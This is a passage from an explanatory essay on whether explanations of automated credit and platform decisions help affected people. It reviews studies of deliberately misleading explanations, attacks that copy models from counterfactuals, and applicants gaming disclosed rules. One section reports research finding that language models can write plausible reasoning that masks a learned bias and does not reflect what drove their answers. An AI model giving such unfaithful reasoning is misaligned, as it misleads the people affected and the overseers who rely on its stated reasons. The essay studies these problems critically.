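| Explanations only reassure people | 30 | 270 | 10% |

The total is the same in the last two rows. To distinguish them, one needs to compare how often people appeal against wrong and right rulings:

D = (share of wrong rulings appealed) − (share of right rulings appealed)

Without explanations, D is 20 percentage points (60% − 40%). It rises to about 28 points if explanations help people judge their case. If explanations only reassure people, D falls to zero, and an appeal is no better than a random check.

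The Dublin figures don't show which happened, because the press release doesn't separate the results for right and wrong rulings. But it is concerning that a general description of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, by 0.80 points compared with 0.93. People can't tell from a general description whether their own ruling is wrong, so it would presumably discourage those with good cases as well as bad ones.

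A better experiment would give some participants a ruling with a mistake they could recognise and others a correct ruling, and would provide an explanation to only some of each group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Adebayo, Dodge and their colleagues all included known faults in their studies, but their participants had nothing to appeal against. The Dublin study measured whether participants intended to appeal but, judging by the press release, did not vary whether the ruling was correct.

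Courts and lenders could also check their own records. If explanations reassured people whether or not the decision was right, the share of appeals that succeed should fall, as it does in the last row of the table. Courts and lenders would also have to review a sample of unchallenged decisions, because these could include the 70 wrong rulings that people accepted.

Some ways of making a process feel fairer could also uncover mistakes. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people consider an AI judge less fair than a human one, and that the gap narrows if the AI's decisions are easier to interpret or if the parties get a hearing. A hearing would also let the applicant with the new job mention the contract, which could expose the mistake if someone took it into account.

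Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that firms should justify their decisions in a form that people can challenge. This would help people judge whether an outcome is acceptable and choose a suitable way to contest it. Ana's lender might write that it counts years at an address because people who have recently moved repay less often. Ana could reply that she moved for a permanent job. The proposal is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally, and a convincing justification could also lead people to drop a good complaint.

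### Operators, onlookers and affected people

Hardly any of the participants in these studies were in Ana's position.

| Study | Participants | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 laypeople | Operators, estimating prices with a model |
| Lucic and colleagues | 75 retail employees and university participants | Operators, assessing a forecasting model |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, about half with experience of training models | Operators, deciding whether to recommend a model |
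| Goyal, Baumler and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Operators, predicting whether borrowers would repay |
| Yacoby and colleagues | 8 judges | Operators, deciding whether to release defendants |
| Dodge and colleagues | 160 crowdworkers | Onlookers, rating fairness |
| Dublin study, reported by ResponseSource | 859 UK adults | Affected people, in an imagined case |

Five of the seven studies tested operators and one tested onlookers. Only the Dublin study asked people to respond as the person affected, and they had to imagine the ruling. None of the seven tested people who had just received a real decision about themselves. Participants in the FTC's study checked their own credit files but received no explanation of a decision.

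Ana would probably notice more data errors than the operators did, because she knows her own history and has more to lose from a mistake.

The same results probably overstate how well people would notice group bias. Goyal and Baumler's participants could compare the model's predictions for ten borrowers, but a newcomer whom Ana's lender refuses sees only one decision.

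## Whether people can tell when an explanation is misleading

The lender's sentence about an income of €38,000 was true, even though it drew Ana's attention away from the two false payments. But researchers have shown that a firm can also produce explanations that hide a model's discrimination. If her lender did this, Ana would have to notice that the explanation itself was misleading.

### One refusal and one reason

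Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a firm that hides the real reason for a decision to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. Someone he turns away can confirm that they are wearing white shoes and were refused entry. But the bouncer also falsely implies that he turns away everyone in white shoes, and one person at the door can't check that.

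Suppose Ana's lender has corrected her file, so that her points add up to 64. But it secretly takes 20 points off foreign nationals, including Ana, which leaves her with 44. The lender refuses her and writes, "We refuse everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years." Ana has lived at hers for one year, so her refusal fits the explanation and she can't find anything wrong with it.

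Knowing more statistics would not help Ana. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect the lie from one decision and one explanation. For any applicant, half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only permitted facts give the same answer as the secret rule. The lender can therefore always describe a rule that uses only permitted facts and fits the decision, and Ana's evidence would be the same if the lender really used that rule.

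### What a second applicant adds

Ana then meets Dario, whom the same lender accepted in the same week.

| | Ana | Dario |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 |
| Years at address | 1 | 1 |
| Points for these facts | 64 | 64 |
| Nationality | Foreign | German |
| Secret deduction | −20 | 0 |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted |

Dario's acceptance contradicts the lender's sentence, which allowed no exceptions. If he earned €60,000, the lender could claim it had forgotten to mention an exception for high earners. But he and Ana have the same income, missed payments and years at an address, so no rule based only on those facts could accept him and refuse her. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an *incoherent pair*. They prove that at least one such pair exists whenever a model's decisions depend on a hidden fact, and that none exists otherwise.

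The pair shows that something other than these three facts led to the different decisions, but it doesn't show that nationality did. Ana and Dario may also differ in how much they already owe. They should compare their files before accusing anyone, because the comparison could uncover a data error. If the lender still had two missed payments on record for Ana, it would have refused her with 34 points and accepted Dario without discriminating.

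Whether people can detect a misleading explanation also depends on its wording. If the lender had written only that length of residence was one of the reasons, Dario's acceptance would not have contradicted it. Le Merrer and Trédan's method works only on explanations that amount to a rule, where the stated facts always lead to the stated decision. A US notice of principal reasons does not state such a rule, so a dishonest lender would be less likely to be caught with a vague notice than with a precise one.

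### How many pairs it takes

Few applicants will meet someone identical to them in every permitted respect, so testers usually have to invent one. Le Merrer and Trédan did this with 30 small neural networks trained on records of 1,000 German bank customers. They chose four facts that the bank might want to hide: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. In the files of 50 customers, they replaced only these four facts with another customer's. On average, the decision changed for 4.25% of the altered files, and each change revealed an incoherent pair.

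If a proportion p of pairs is incoherent, the chance that n randomly chosen pairs all fail to reveal anything is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding at least one, a tester therefore needs

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Facts exchanged | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
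| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |

The paper gives higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, but these correspond to a 99.9% chance, not the 99% it mentions. Either way, Ana could not do this alone. A consumer group could if the lender let it submit hundreds of invented applications, but Le Merrer and Trédan point out that firms can limit the number of queries or block people who send too many.

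Random testing is also inefficient. The secret 20-point deduction changes the decision only for foreign applicants whose other points total between 50 and 69. If one applicant in ten falls in that range, a tester choosing at random would need 44 pairs for a 99% chance of finding such an applicant. A tester who knew roughly where the threshold was could find one on the first try.

Finding no incoherent pair doesn't prove that the lender's explanations are honest. Proving that would require trying every possible combination of facts, and realistic models have far too many to try. This is partly why Le Merrer and Trédan call for cryptographic proofs, like those described earlier, and for systems that let people pool what firms tell them.

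### Explanations from an opponent

Many explanation methods come from settings where everyone wants the truth, such as when developers look for faults in their own model. But a bank that has refused an applicant knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that methods for explaining a black box after the fact are unsuitable for such disputes.

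Their argument holds even if the bank never lies. Using the German credit data and an ordinary model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, and the bank would be free to pick among them. Feature attributions give the bank just as much choice. When Bordt and colleagues applied four standard methods to the same prediction by the same model, the results differed on which facts had mattered most. There is no correct attribution to compare them with, so an applicant who suspected the bank of choosing the most convenient method could not show that its answer was wrong.

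Bordt and colleagues also trained a model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels, so it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP charts for the two versions were hard to tell apart. If readers can't tell from a chart whether a model has learned anything, they are unlikely to be able to tell whether it is fair.

They conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the firm's explanations and test the decisions directly. Anyone checking whether an explanation matches the model has to query it anyway, and could use the same queries to look for discrimination.

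The best reply to this is that although Ana may deal with the lender only once, the lender explains thousands of refusals, and applicants can compare the explanations. Bordt and colleagues themselves accept that someone who has to keep explaining decisions over a long period has a reason to tell the truth, provided that others can test the explanations.

An explanation also gives applicants a claim they can try to disprove. If the lender had told Ana nothing, she would have needed to find someone like Dario, who matched her on every permitted fact. But if the lender writes that it refuses everyone with less than two years at their address, anyone it accepted after a shorter stay is a counterexample, whatever they earn. The explanation makes a lie much easier to expose, so it isn't redundant.

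This reply is convincing for explanations that state a definite rule. It also works for counterfactuals if someone has what-if access and can enter the €38,000. It doesn't work for feature attributions, because no observation would contradict them. Neither side of the argument matters much for a list of recorded data, because Ana knows whether she missed a payment, however hostile the lender is. Bordt and colleagues also expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to simple, readable models, though they want research to confirm this.

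### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how people respond to a misleading explanation. They asked 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender.

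The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted it to use. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender shown? | Jail and court record shown? | Share who trusted the model |
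|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants, and the students saw these figures. They had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. Neither the figures nor the warning kept them from being misled. An explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions while using different facts about people than the model does, because such facts are related to one another.

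Each student saw only one version, so the table compares groups and doesn't show anyone changing their mind. Each group had about ten students, so one different answer would move a percentage by around ten points. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but a difference between about 10% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The study measured trust and did not ask students whether they suspected an explanation was misleading. But they probably could not have detected it, because they knew that race should not count, looked for it in the explanation, and didn't find it.

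Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students explore several explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The group is tiny, but the result is consistent with the bouncer problem, in which people need more than one answer to expose a lie. The students' questions worked because the software gave true answers, and a firm that ran such a tool itself could make it give false ones.

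### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

Outsiders can rarely check a real firm's explanations, because they don't know the true reasons for its decisions. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, solved this problem by buying advertisements on Facebook, so they knew exactly whom they had asked it to reach. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and fetched the explanations behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button.

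In 79 campaigns, the researchers selected people by two or three characteristics. Every volunteer who saw one of these advertisements had all the selected characteristics, but Facebook never named more than one, so all the explanations were incomplete. When the researchers combined two characteristics of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook named the more common, and therefore less distinctive, one in all 52 explanations they collected. For example, it would mention an interest in video games, which 915 million users had, and leave out an interest in photography, which 659 million had.

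Facebook's explanations also had a second part, which listed other reasons that might apply. The researchers did not select people by location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation for those campaigns included the possibility that the advertiser wanted people who lived in or near a particular place. Andreou and colleagues suspect that Facebook's software filled in the user's current location whenever the advertiser hadn't chosen one, and they do not believe that Facebook misled people deliberately.

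A user would have had no reason to doubt either part, because Facebook had really used the interest and the location was correct. Facebook had also hedged with "one reason" and "may", so even a user who met the advertiser could hardly have accused it of lying.

Comparing two of Facebook's own disclosures revealed more. One was its explanations of why users saw particular advertisements, and the other was a page showing users the characteristics it had recorded about them. For 24 of the 35 volunteers, the researchers found characteristics that appeared in the explanations but never on the page, 205 in all. A user could in principle find such gaps alone, although the researchers used software that collected the page every day for five months.

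The page was also vague about where its information came from. About 97% of its 9,929 explanations gave only a general source, such as the user having liked a page related to an interest, without identifying which page the user had liked. If Facebook had recorded a false interest, the user would have struggled to find out why.

### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to collect TikTok's reasons for recommending videos. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never written a comment.

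This kind of falsehood is much easier to notice than Facebook's. People who never comment know they don't, just as Ana knows she paid her bills. But someone who comments occasionally would probably believe the same explanation, whether or not it was true of a particular video. TikTok also always included some general reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country, which users can't check from their own experience.

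TikTok's prompt also hedges by introducing the reasons with the words "may include", according to the trade publication Social Media Today. This makes it harder to call the sentence about comments a lie, but the sentence is still wrong about an account with no comments.

Comparing notes with another user would help less here than it helped Ana and Dario, because recommending one video doesn't rule out recommending another, whereas a lender can't both accept and refuse the same application. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar et al., 2025) found that even the feeds of accounts behaving identically were only 11% similar on average, compared with 35% in an audit about three years earlier. A difference between two feeds is therefore weak evidence of a hidden reason, and a share such as 34% may soon be out of date.

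A user could instead ask TikTok for a copy of their data and compare it with the reasons TikTok gives. When Mosnar and colleagues did this for their automated accounts, the list of watched videos was almost exact, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people had used only through the website. Someone checking a reason based on their likes might therefore wrongly conclude that TikTok had made it up.

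### Reasons written by a language model

A lender could also ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to read an application and write a decision with reasons. The reasons might mislead Ana without anyone intending it. Suppose the model refuses her because of her place of birth but writes that she moved too recently. The explanation describes her correctly and fits the refusal, so she can't tell from it that her place of birth mattered, and the lender may believe it too.

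Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model can produce plausible legal reasoning that masks a bias learned from its training data. The paper counts the text as a faithful explanation only if the answer depends on the written steps and those steps include everything critical to the answer, though not every calculation. The reasoning should also be sound, which is a separate requirement because a faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning.

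*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a model's answer can bypass its written reasoning. When the reasoning is faithful, information passes from the question into the written steps, and from there into the answer. But the model can also draw on the question directly when it answers, in which case the steps may not affect the answer. To measure this, researchers compare the model's normal answers with those it gives when they block its access to either the question or the written steps.

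*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how necessary the written steps of 16 leading models were to their answers, on tasks that included judging whether reviews were positive and solving school mathematics problems. General-purpose models scored below 18%. Some models trained specifically to reason did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on mathematics. But writing more did not guarantee a higher score. Grok-4 scored 1.4% on the reviews in its reasoning mode, lower than in its ordinary mode.

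A low score doesn't prove that the written reasons are false. If Ana's file contained two grounds for refusal, both could be genuine even if the model still refused her after someone deleted one from its reasoning. The tasks were also very different from lending, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, notes that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is built up. A lender therefore couldn't rely on a good result in mathematics and would have to test the model on loan applications.

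Ana cannot run such tests, and she cannot tell from a fluent paragraph that she needs them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about legal, medical and financial decisions, where unfaithful reasoning may lead users to think they understand a model better than they do.

### A summary in place of the reasoning

Some providers show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary is incomplete, and even the full reasoning may be a poor guide to what drove the answer. *Lie to Me* cites a study which found that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows to users. If so, providers that withhold the internal reasoning leave users with weaker evidence of what drove the answer.

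The summary would probably leave out the details that Ana could check. The full reasoning might include "two missed payments in the past year", and the summary only "a weak payment history". She would immediately recognise the first as false, even if the payments had played no part in the decision. The second might seem harsh to her, but not factually wrong.

Researchers would also lose a way to test explanations if they had only a summary of the written steps. They could no longer delete or change a step to see whether the answer changes. They could only compare the summary with the decision, and a well-written summary will fit the decision whatever caused it.

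Testers can still compare decisions, as Ana and Dario did, but they need more of them because language models can give different answers to the same question. If a model accepts a borderline application 70% of the time, two identical copies will get different decisions in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so different decisions on one pair of applications don't show that the model responded to a difference between them. A tester would have to submit each version many times. If the model accepted 70 of 100 applications with a German nationality and 50 of 100 otherwise identical ones with a foreign nationality, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, whatever reasons the model had written.

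## Whether fuller explanations let people game or copy the model

A consumer group that submits hundreds of invented applications to catch a dishonest lender is doing much the same thing as a competitor trying to copy the lender's model, so even an honest lender has a reason to limit such access. That reason is stronger if a competitor needs only a few answers to copy the model, or if applicants who knew the rule could gain a lot by faking their data.

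### Four scores or two dozen decisions

Suppose Ana's lender offers what-if access and reports the score each time. A competitor could enter her file and then change one fact at a time.

| Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Score | Change from 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 2 | 1 | 34 | |
| €31,000 | 2 | 1 | 36 | +2 |
| €30,000 | 1 | 1 | 49 | +15 |
| €30,000 | 2 | 2 | 38 | +4 |

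The competitor can work out all three weights from the changes. It still lacks the threshold, but could find it with a few more tries at scores around 50 if the lender also reported its decisions.

With yes-or-no answers, the competitor would learn almost nothing from these four files, because the lender refuses them all. It would have to search for the lowest income the lender accepts for a given file. If incomes run from zero to €127,500 in steps of €500, there are 256 possibilities, and eight tries are enough if each one halves the remaining range. The lowest accepted income is €38,000 for Ana's file, €30,500 if she had one missed payment instead of two, and €36,000 if she had two years at her address instead of one.

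After these 24 tries, the competitor knows that a missed payment counts as much as €7,500 of income, and a year at an address as much as €2,000. It can't tell that the weights are 2, 15 and 4, because doubling every weight and the threshold would lead to the same decisions. But it doesn't need the exact weights to copy the decisions.

A counterfactual explanation saves a competitor from having to search for the decision boundary, where the answer changes from no to yes. For example, "With an income of €38,000 you would have been accepted" describes an application exactly on that boundary. This one sentence reveals as much as eight yes-or-no answers.

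### When one explanation reveals the rule

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that if a model is a weighted sum, a single counterfactual can be enough to reproduce all its decisions. This depends on how the lender measures the distance between two files. If it uses ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest accepted file differs from Ana's in every entry, and each entry changes in proportion to its weight:

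change = (50 − 34) ÷ (2² + 15² + 4²) × (2, −15, 4) ≈ (0.13, −0.98, 0.26)

The lender would tell Ana that it would have accepted her with an income of €30,131, 1.02 missed payments and 1.26 years at her address. A competitor could work out the ratio 2 : −15 : 4 from the three changes. Ana would be confused, because nobody can miss 1.02 payments. The proof assumes that every input can take any value, which is rarely true of a credit file.

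If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, the nearest accepted file usually differs in only one entry. To copy the rule, a competitor may then need one more counterfactual than there are inputs, which would be four for Ana's lender. This way of measuring distance therefore makes the explanation readable and also reveals less of the rule.

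Otto and colleagues also considered counterfactuals with a safety margin, which stay valid if the person's circumstances turn out slightly different. A competitor copying the model then needs an additional yes-or-no answer for each counterfactual. The margin would also protect Ana if she planned to earn €38,000 and ended up earning a little less.

Feature attributions can reveal more than a short counterfactual does. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied gradients, which measure how fast the result changes as each input changes. In a weighted sum, these rates are the weights. One gradient was enough to copy a simple model that recognised handwritten digits from 784 pixels, whereas copying it from predictions alone would take 784 predictions. A copy of a small neural network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000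 predictions. For two much larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. All these models classified images, so the numbers may not apply to loan decisions.

The Bayreuth court's order against SCHUFA would reveal just as much about a rule like Ana's. Leaving out her income of €30,000 lowers her score by 60 points, or 2 for every €1,000, and leaving out the other factors changes it by 15 and 4 points. One letter would therefore reveal all the lender's weights. The judges doubted that anyone could rebuild SCHUFA's system this way, which is plausible for a complicated model but not for a simple sum.

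### Copies of larger models

Neural networks have no short list of weights to read off, so someone who wants to copy one trains a second network on its answers and explanations. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) did this in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. With 250 queries, each returning a decision and a counterfactual, their copies made the same decision as the original in about 90% or more of test cases.

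Some earlier attempts to copy a model treated each counterfactual as an ordinary example of a person with the opposite result. But a neural network's decision boundary tends to fall some distance from its training examples, so the copied boundary can end up in the wrong place. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, corrected this by training the copy to place counterfactuals close to the boundary. They also used counterfactuals only for people the model had refused, which are probably the only ones a real lender would provide.

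| What the model predicted | Agreement after 1,000 queries (Aïvodji and colleagues) | Agreement after 400 queries (Dissanayake and Dutta) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 94% | 94% |
| Reoffending | 93% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 98% | 99% |
| Repayment of home equity loans | Not tested | 96% |

The two teams copied different networks, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Dissanayake and Dutta's results assume that the copier knows the original network's structure, but agreement was still between 94% and 97% without this knowledge. Knowing what typical applicants look like matters more. When Aïvodji and colleagues queried the income model with people invented at random, agreement after 1,000 queries fell to about 85%.

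Agreement can overstate how well a copy reproduces a model. If a lender accepts 90% of applicants, a copy that accepts everybody agrees with it 90% of the time. Still, the explanations helped. Without them, Aïvodji and colleagues reached only 81% agreement with the income model, using 8,059 of its answers.

Some kinds of counterfactual make a lender's model harder to copy than others. In Dissanayake and Dutta's tests on home equity loans, a copy built from 200 of the closest counterfactuals agreed with the original model 96% of the time. A method that generates more realistic applicants reduced agreement to 82%. Another method, which returns the most similar person the model accepted, left agreement at 96% and would also show one customer's data to another.

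In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They argue that researchers should test each attack with and without explanations. In one study that came close to this comparison, explanations improved copies of image models by 1 to 9 percentage points. Withholding explanations doesn't rule out copying, because an attacker can approximate them from the model's predictions.

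### One applicant with one letter

These experiments required hundreds of explanations, but Ana receives only one. If her lender used 250 inputs, the sentence about €38,000 would tell her almost nothing about the other 249. The risk comes from someone who collects many letters or can ask unlimited questions.

Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that limiting queries would stop their attack. It needs few queries, all of which resemble ordinary ones, and an attacker can spread them over several false accounts. This is a serious objection for an online service open to anyone, but a lender is better protected because it can check who its applicants are and explain only real refusals. A competitor would have to recruit several hundred refused applicants and persuade them to share their letters.

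A consumer group looking for bias would have to do the same, so a lender can't easily block one without blocking the other. Dissanayake and Dutta also suggest that applicants could pool explanations to estimate their chances before they apply, which matters where every credit card application lowers their credit score.

Ana needs only two yes-or-no answers to find out how the mistake in her file affected the decision. The lender's software would accept her with no missed payments but not with one, so both missed-payment entries would have to be removed for her to be accepted. Even three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations, so a competitor could learn very little from them. Limiting her to three or four exact scores would protect the lender much less.

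### Paying off a debt and hiding one

An applicant who clears a debt by borrowing from a relative is gaming the lender's rule, because they still owe the money. Their file looks the same as that of an applicant who paid off the debt from savings, which isn't gaming because it makes them more likely to repay a new loan.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold. The rule must be an imperfect measure of what the firm cares about, and the disclosure must concern something people can change. The change must also be worthwhile for them, and it must raise their score without making them better candidates.

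Ana's three inputs differ a great deal on these tests. She can't change her past payments. A higher income would normally make her more likely to repay, and the lender can ask for payslips. Years at an address are the easiest to game, but the lender could prevent most of that by checking addresses, without hiding anything.

Some strategic behaviour even corrects the model's mistakes. The applicant who moved for a permanent job scored 48, two points too few. If this applicant learned that the address counted and waited a year before applying again, the score would be 52. The lender would gain a good customer, but the applicant would have waited needlessly.

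### The cost of faking

Economists usually describe gaming as a trade-off between what people gain from a higher score and what it costs them to fake one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) use a simple version in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and that faking d extra units costs ½cd², so that each additional unit is harder to fake than the one before. The person's gain is

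βd − ½cd²

which is greatest when d = β ÷ c. If the rule pays 12 shillings per phone call, someone for whom c is 2 makes six extra calls, and someone for whom c is 12 makes one.

If everybody made six extra calls, the firm could subtract six from each total and lose no information. But some people find calls easier to fake than others do, so a firm that sees a high total can't tell whether the person naturally makes many calls or faked some of them.

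A firm that expects people to game its rule can give less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake. It looks for the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them, even though those weights fit its old data slightly less well.

### An experiment with hidden and disclosed rules in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some Kenyan lenders use similar data to calculate credit scores. In the first months, the researchers paid people to change particular behaviours, such as how many texts they sent, and used their responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake.

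Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants did not see the rule. Others saw the formula written out in words, along with sliders that calculated the payment for different behaviour. One example in the online appendix starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and adds 5 for every 10 calls made.

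| Type of rule | Loss of performance when disclosed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 5.9 points |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | 9.3% | 4.2 points |

Disclosure made both types of rule less accurate, but rules that anticipated gaming lost less than half as much accuracy as rules that did not. The standard errors are large, so the true loss for rules that anticipated gaming could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

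The improvement came from giving less weight to behavior that was estimated to be easier to change. If people were paid the same for each extra text as for each extra call, the model predicts that they would add about 14 times as many texts as calls. In the appendix's final version of the rule for income, anticipating gaming cut the weight on sent texts by about 80% and the weight on calls by about 20%.

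The 23% is probably too high for most of the explanations in Ana's case. Participants received the whole formula and a calculator, and they were free to send pointless texts. A bank's record of missed payments is much harder to fake. The researchers also deliberately studied behaviour that doesn't affect the outcome. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) acknowledge in an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, that their model leaves out cases like a student who responds to a test by studying. The experiment therefore measures the harm from disclosure but not the benefit from people who really improve. However, a mortgage would give people a much stronger motive to cheat than these payments did.

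People can game hidden rules too. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months. He worked out its algorithm, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

### When secrecy makes decisions less accurate

In theory, disclosure can make a rule that ignores gaming much less accurate. In one simulation, with numbers chosen to show how large the effect can be, Björkegren and colleagues found that a standard rule's average squared error rose from 0.25 on the original data to about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Retraining it on the new behaviour didn't help, because people adapted again and the rule alternated between two bad versions. A rule that anticipated gaming had an error of about 7.

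But secrecy can also do harm, according to two papers that Cofone and Strandburg cite. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues compared secret rules with published ones designed to withstand gaming, and found that publishing can make predictions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Qiaochu Wang and colleagues found that disclosure may improve a model's predictions even when gaming takes little effort.

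A change to the example of Ana's lender shows how the first result is possible. Suppose that anyone who knows the rule can easily gain 4 undeserved points by claiming an extra year at their address. The lender expects this and raises its threshold from 50 to 54. If it publishes the rule, everyone claims the extra points, and it accepts the same people as before. If it keeps the rule secret, only people with the right contacts know about the trick. An honest applicant with 52 points is then rejected, while a well-connected one with 50 claims the extra 4 and is accepted. In this example, secrecy helps privileged people most, which is the effect Huang and Grote worry disclosure will have.

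The second result is possible if good applicants find it easier to respond. Suppose the lender gives points for submitting a year of household accounts. Preparing them for the application doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. But if reliable people already keep accounts and others would have to invent them, most of the accounts submitted after the rule is published will come from reliable people, and the lender's predictions will improve. If unreliable people were better at inventing accounts, publishing the rule would make the predictions worse. A lender therefore has to measure who responds before it can claim that disclosure would harm accuracy.

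### Whose interests secrecy protects

Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which the public relies on the organisations that make these decisions to act as its agents, though they may put their own interests first. A firm may keep a rule secret because disclosure would invite fraud or because it would reveal that the rule is bad, and outsiders hear the same argument either way.

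They accept secrecy about an innovation only as far as a firm needs it to recover its investment before competitors copy the product. A public agency that builds its own model with public money has no such need. A company that develops a model to order usually doesn't either, since it can include the cost in its price. A company that sells a standard product to many customers, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, has a better case for secrecy, but it may be able to rely instead on being first to market, or on copyright and patents. Disclosure also has an economic benefit, because competitors can improve on a model instead of reinventing it.

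Ana's lender is a private business with competitors, so it has a plausible claim to keep its weights secret. That claim doesn't cover the entries in her file, which the lender didn't invest in developing.

Cofone and Strandburg would start with error rates to separate good claims from bad ones. Firms can disclose these rates without helping anyone copy or game the model. If a firm's errors fell much more heavily on one group, or were mostly of one kind, the law would presume that the firm must disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. For example, a lender that wrongly refused 20% of creditworthy newcomers but only 5% of other creditworthy applicants would have to explain why.

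This is a sensible way to decide who must disclose more, but lenders would struggle to produce the figures because they rarely learn which refused applicants would have repaid. They also have little reason to find out, since a default costs them money directly while a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant.

### What the lender could disclose at little cost

For a points rule like the one that scored Ana, the disclosures compare as follows.

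| What Ana receives | What a competitor could learn from it | Does it alert her to the false payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Her recorded data | Which facts the lender uses | Yes |
| The decision on her corrected file | That one more file passes | No, but it shows that they mattered |
| "With an income of €38,000 you would have been accepted" | One point on the decision boundary | No |
| Her score without each entry | All three weights | Yes |
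| Exact scores for any values she enters | All three weights, after four tries | Probably, if she enters her true record |

A plain copy of the applicant's own data is the best place to start. It contains no model weights, and Oksuz and colleagues don't list it among the explanations that attackers have used. It does reveal which facts the lender uses, but the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already requires that disclosure.

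Someone could still misuse the list by disputing a missed payment that really happened, hoping the bank won't answer in time. The remedy is to check the evidence properly rather than hide the data, because hiding it would also stop people like Ana from disputing false entries.

The list and a yes-or-no decision on the corrected file would be enough for Ana. The income sentence gives a competitor more information than the decision does, and it helps Ana less.

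The lender's choice is harder with the applicant who moved for a permanent job. The lender would have to reveal that years at an address count in order to prompt this applicant to mention the job, and years at an address is the easiest of its three inputs to fake. Asking for proof of the address would limit cheating, though some people would still get away with it.

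## What model cards and published audits tell an affected person

A lender can publish how often its model makes mistakes without revealing the model's weights. Such figures usually appear in a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections. A refused applicant could use these sections roughly as follows.

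| Sections | Contents | Possible use to a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date, contact address | Knowing whom to write to |
| Intended use | Purposes the developer had in mind, and purposes to avoid | Objecting if the lender uses the model for something else |
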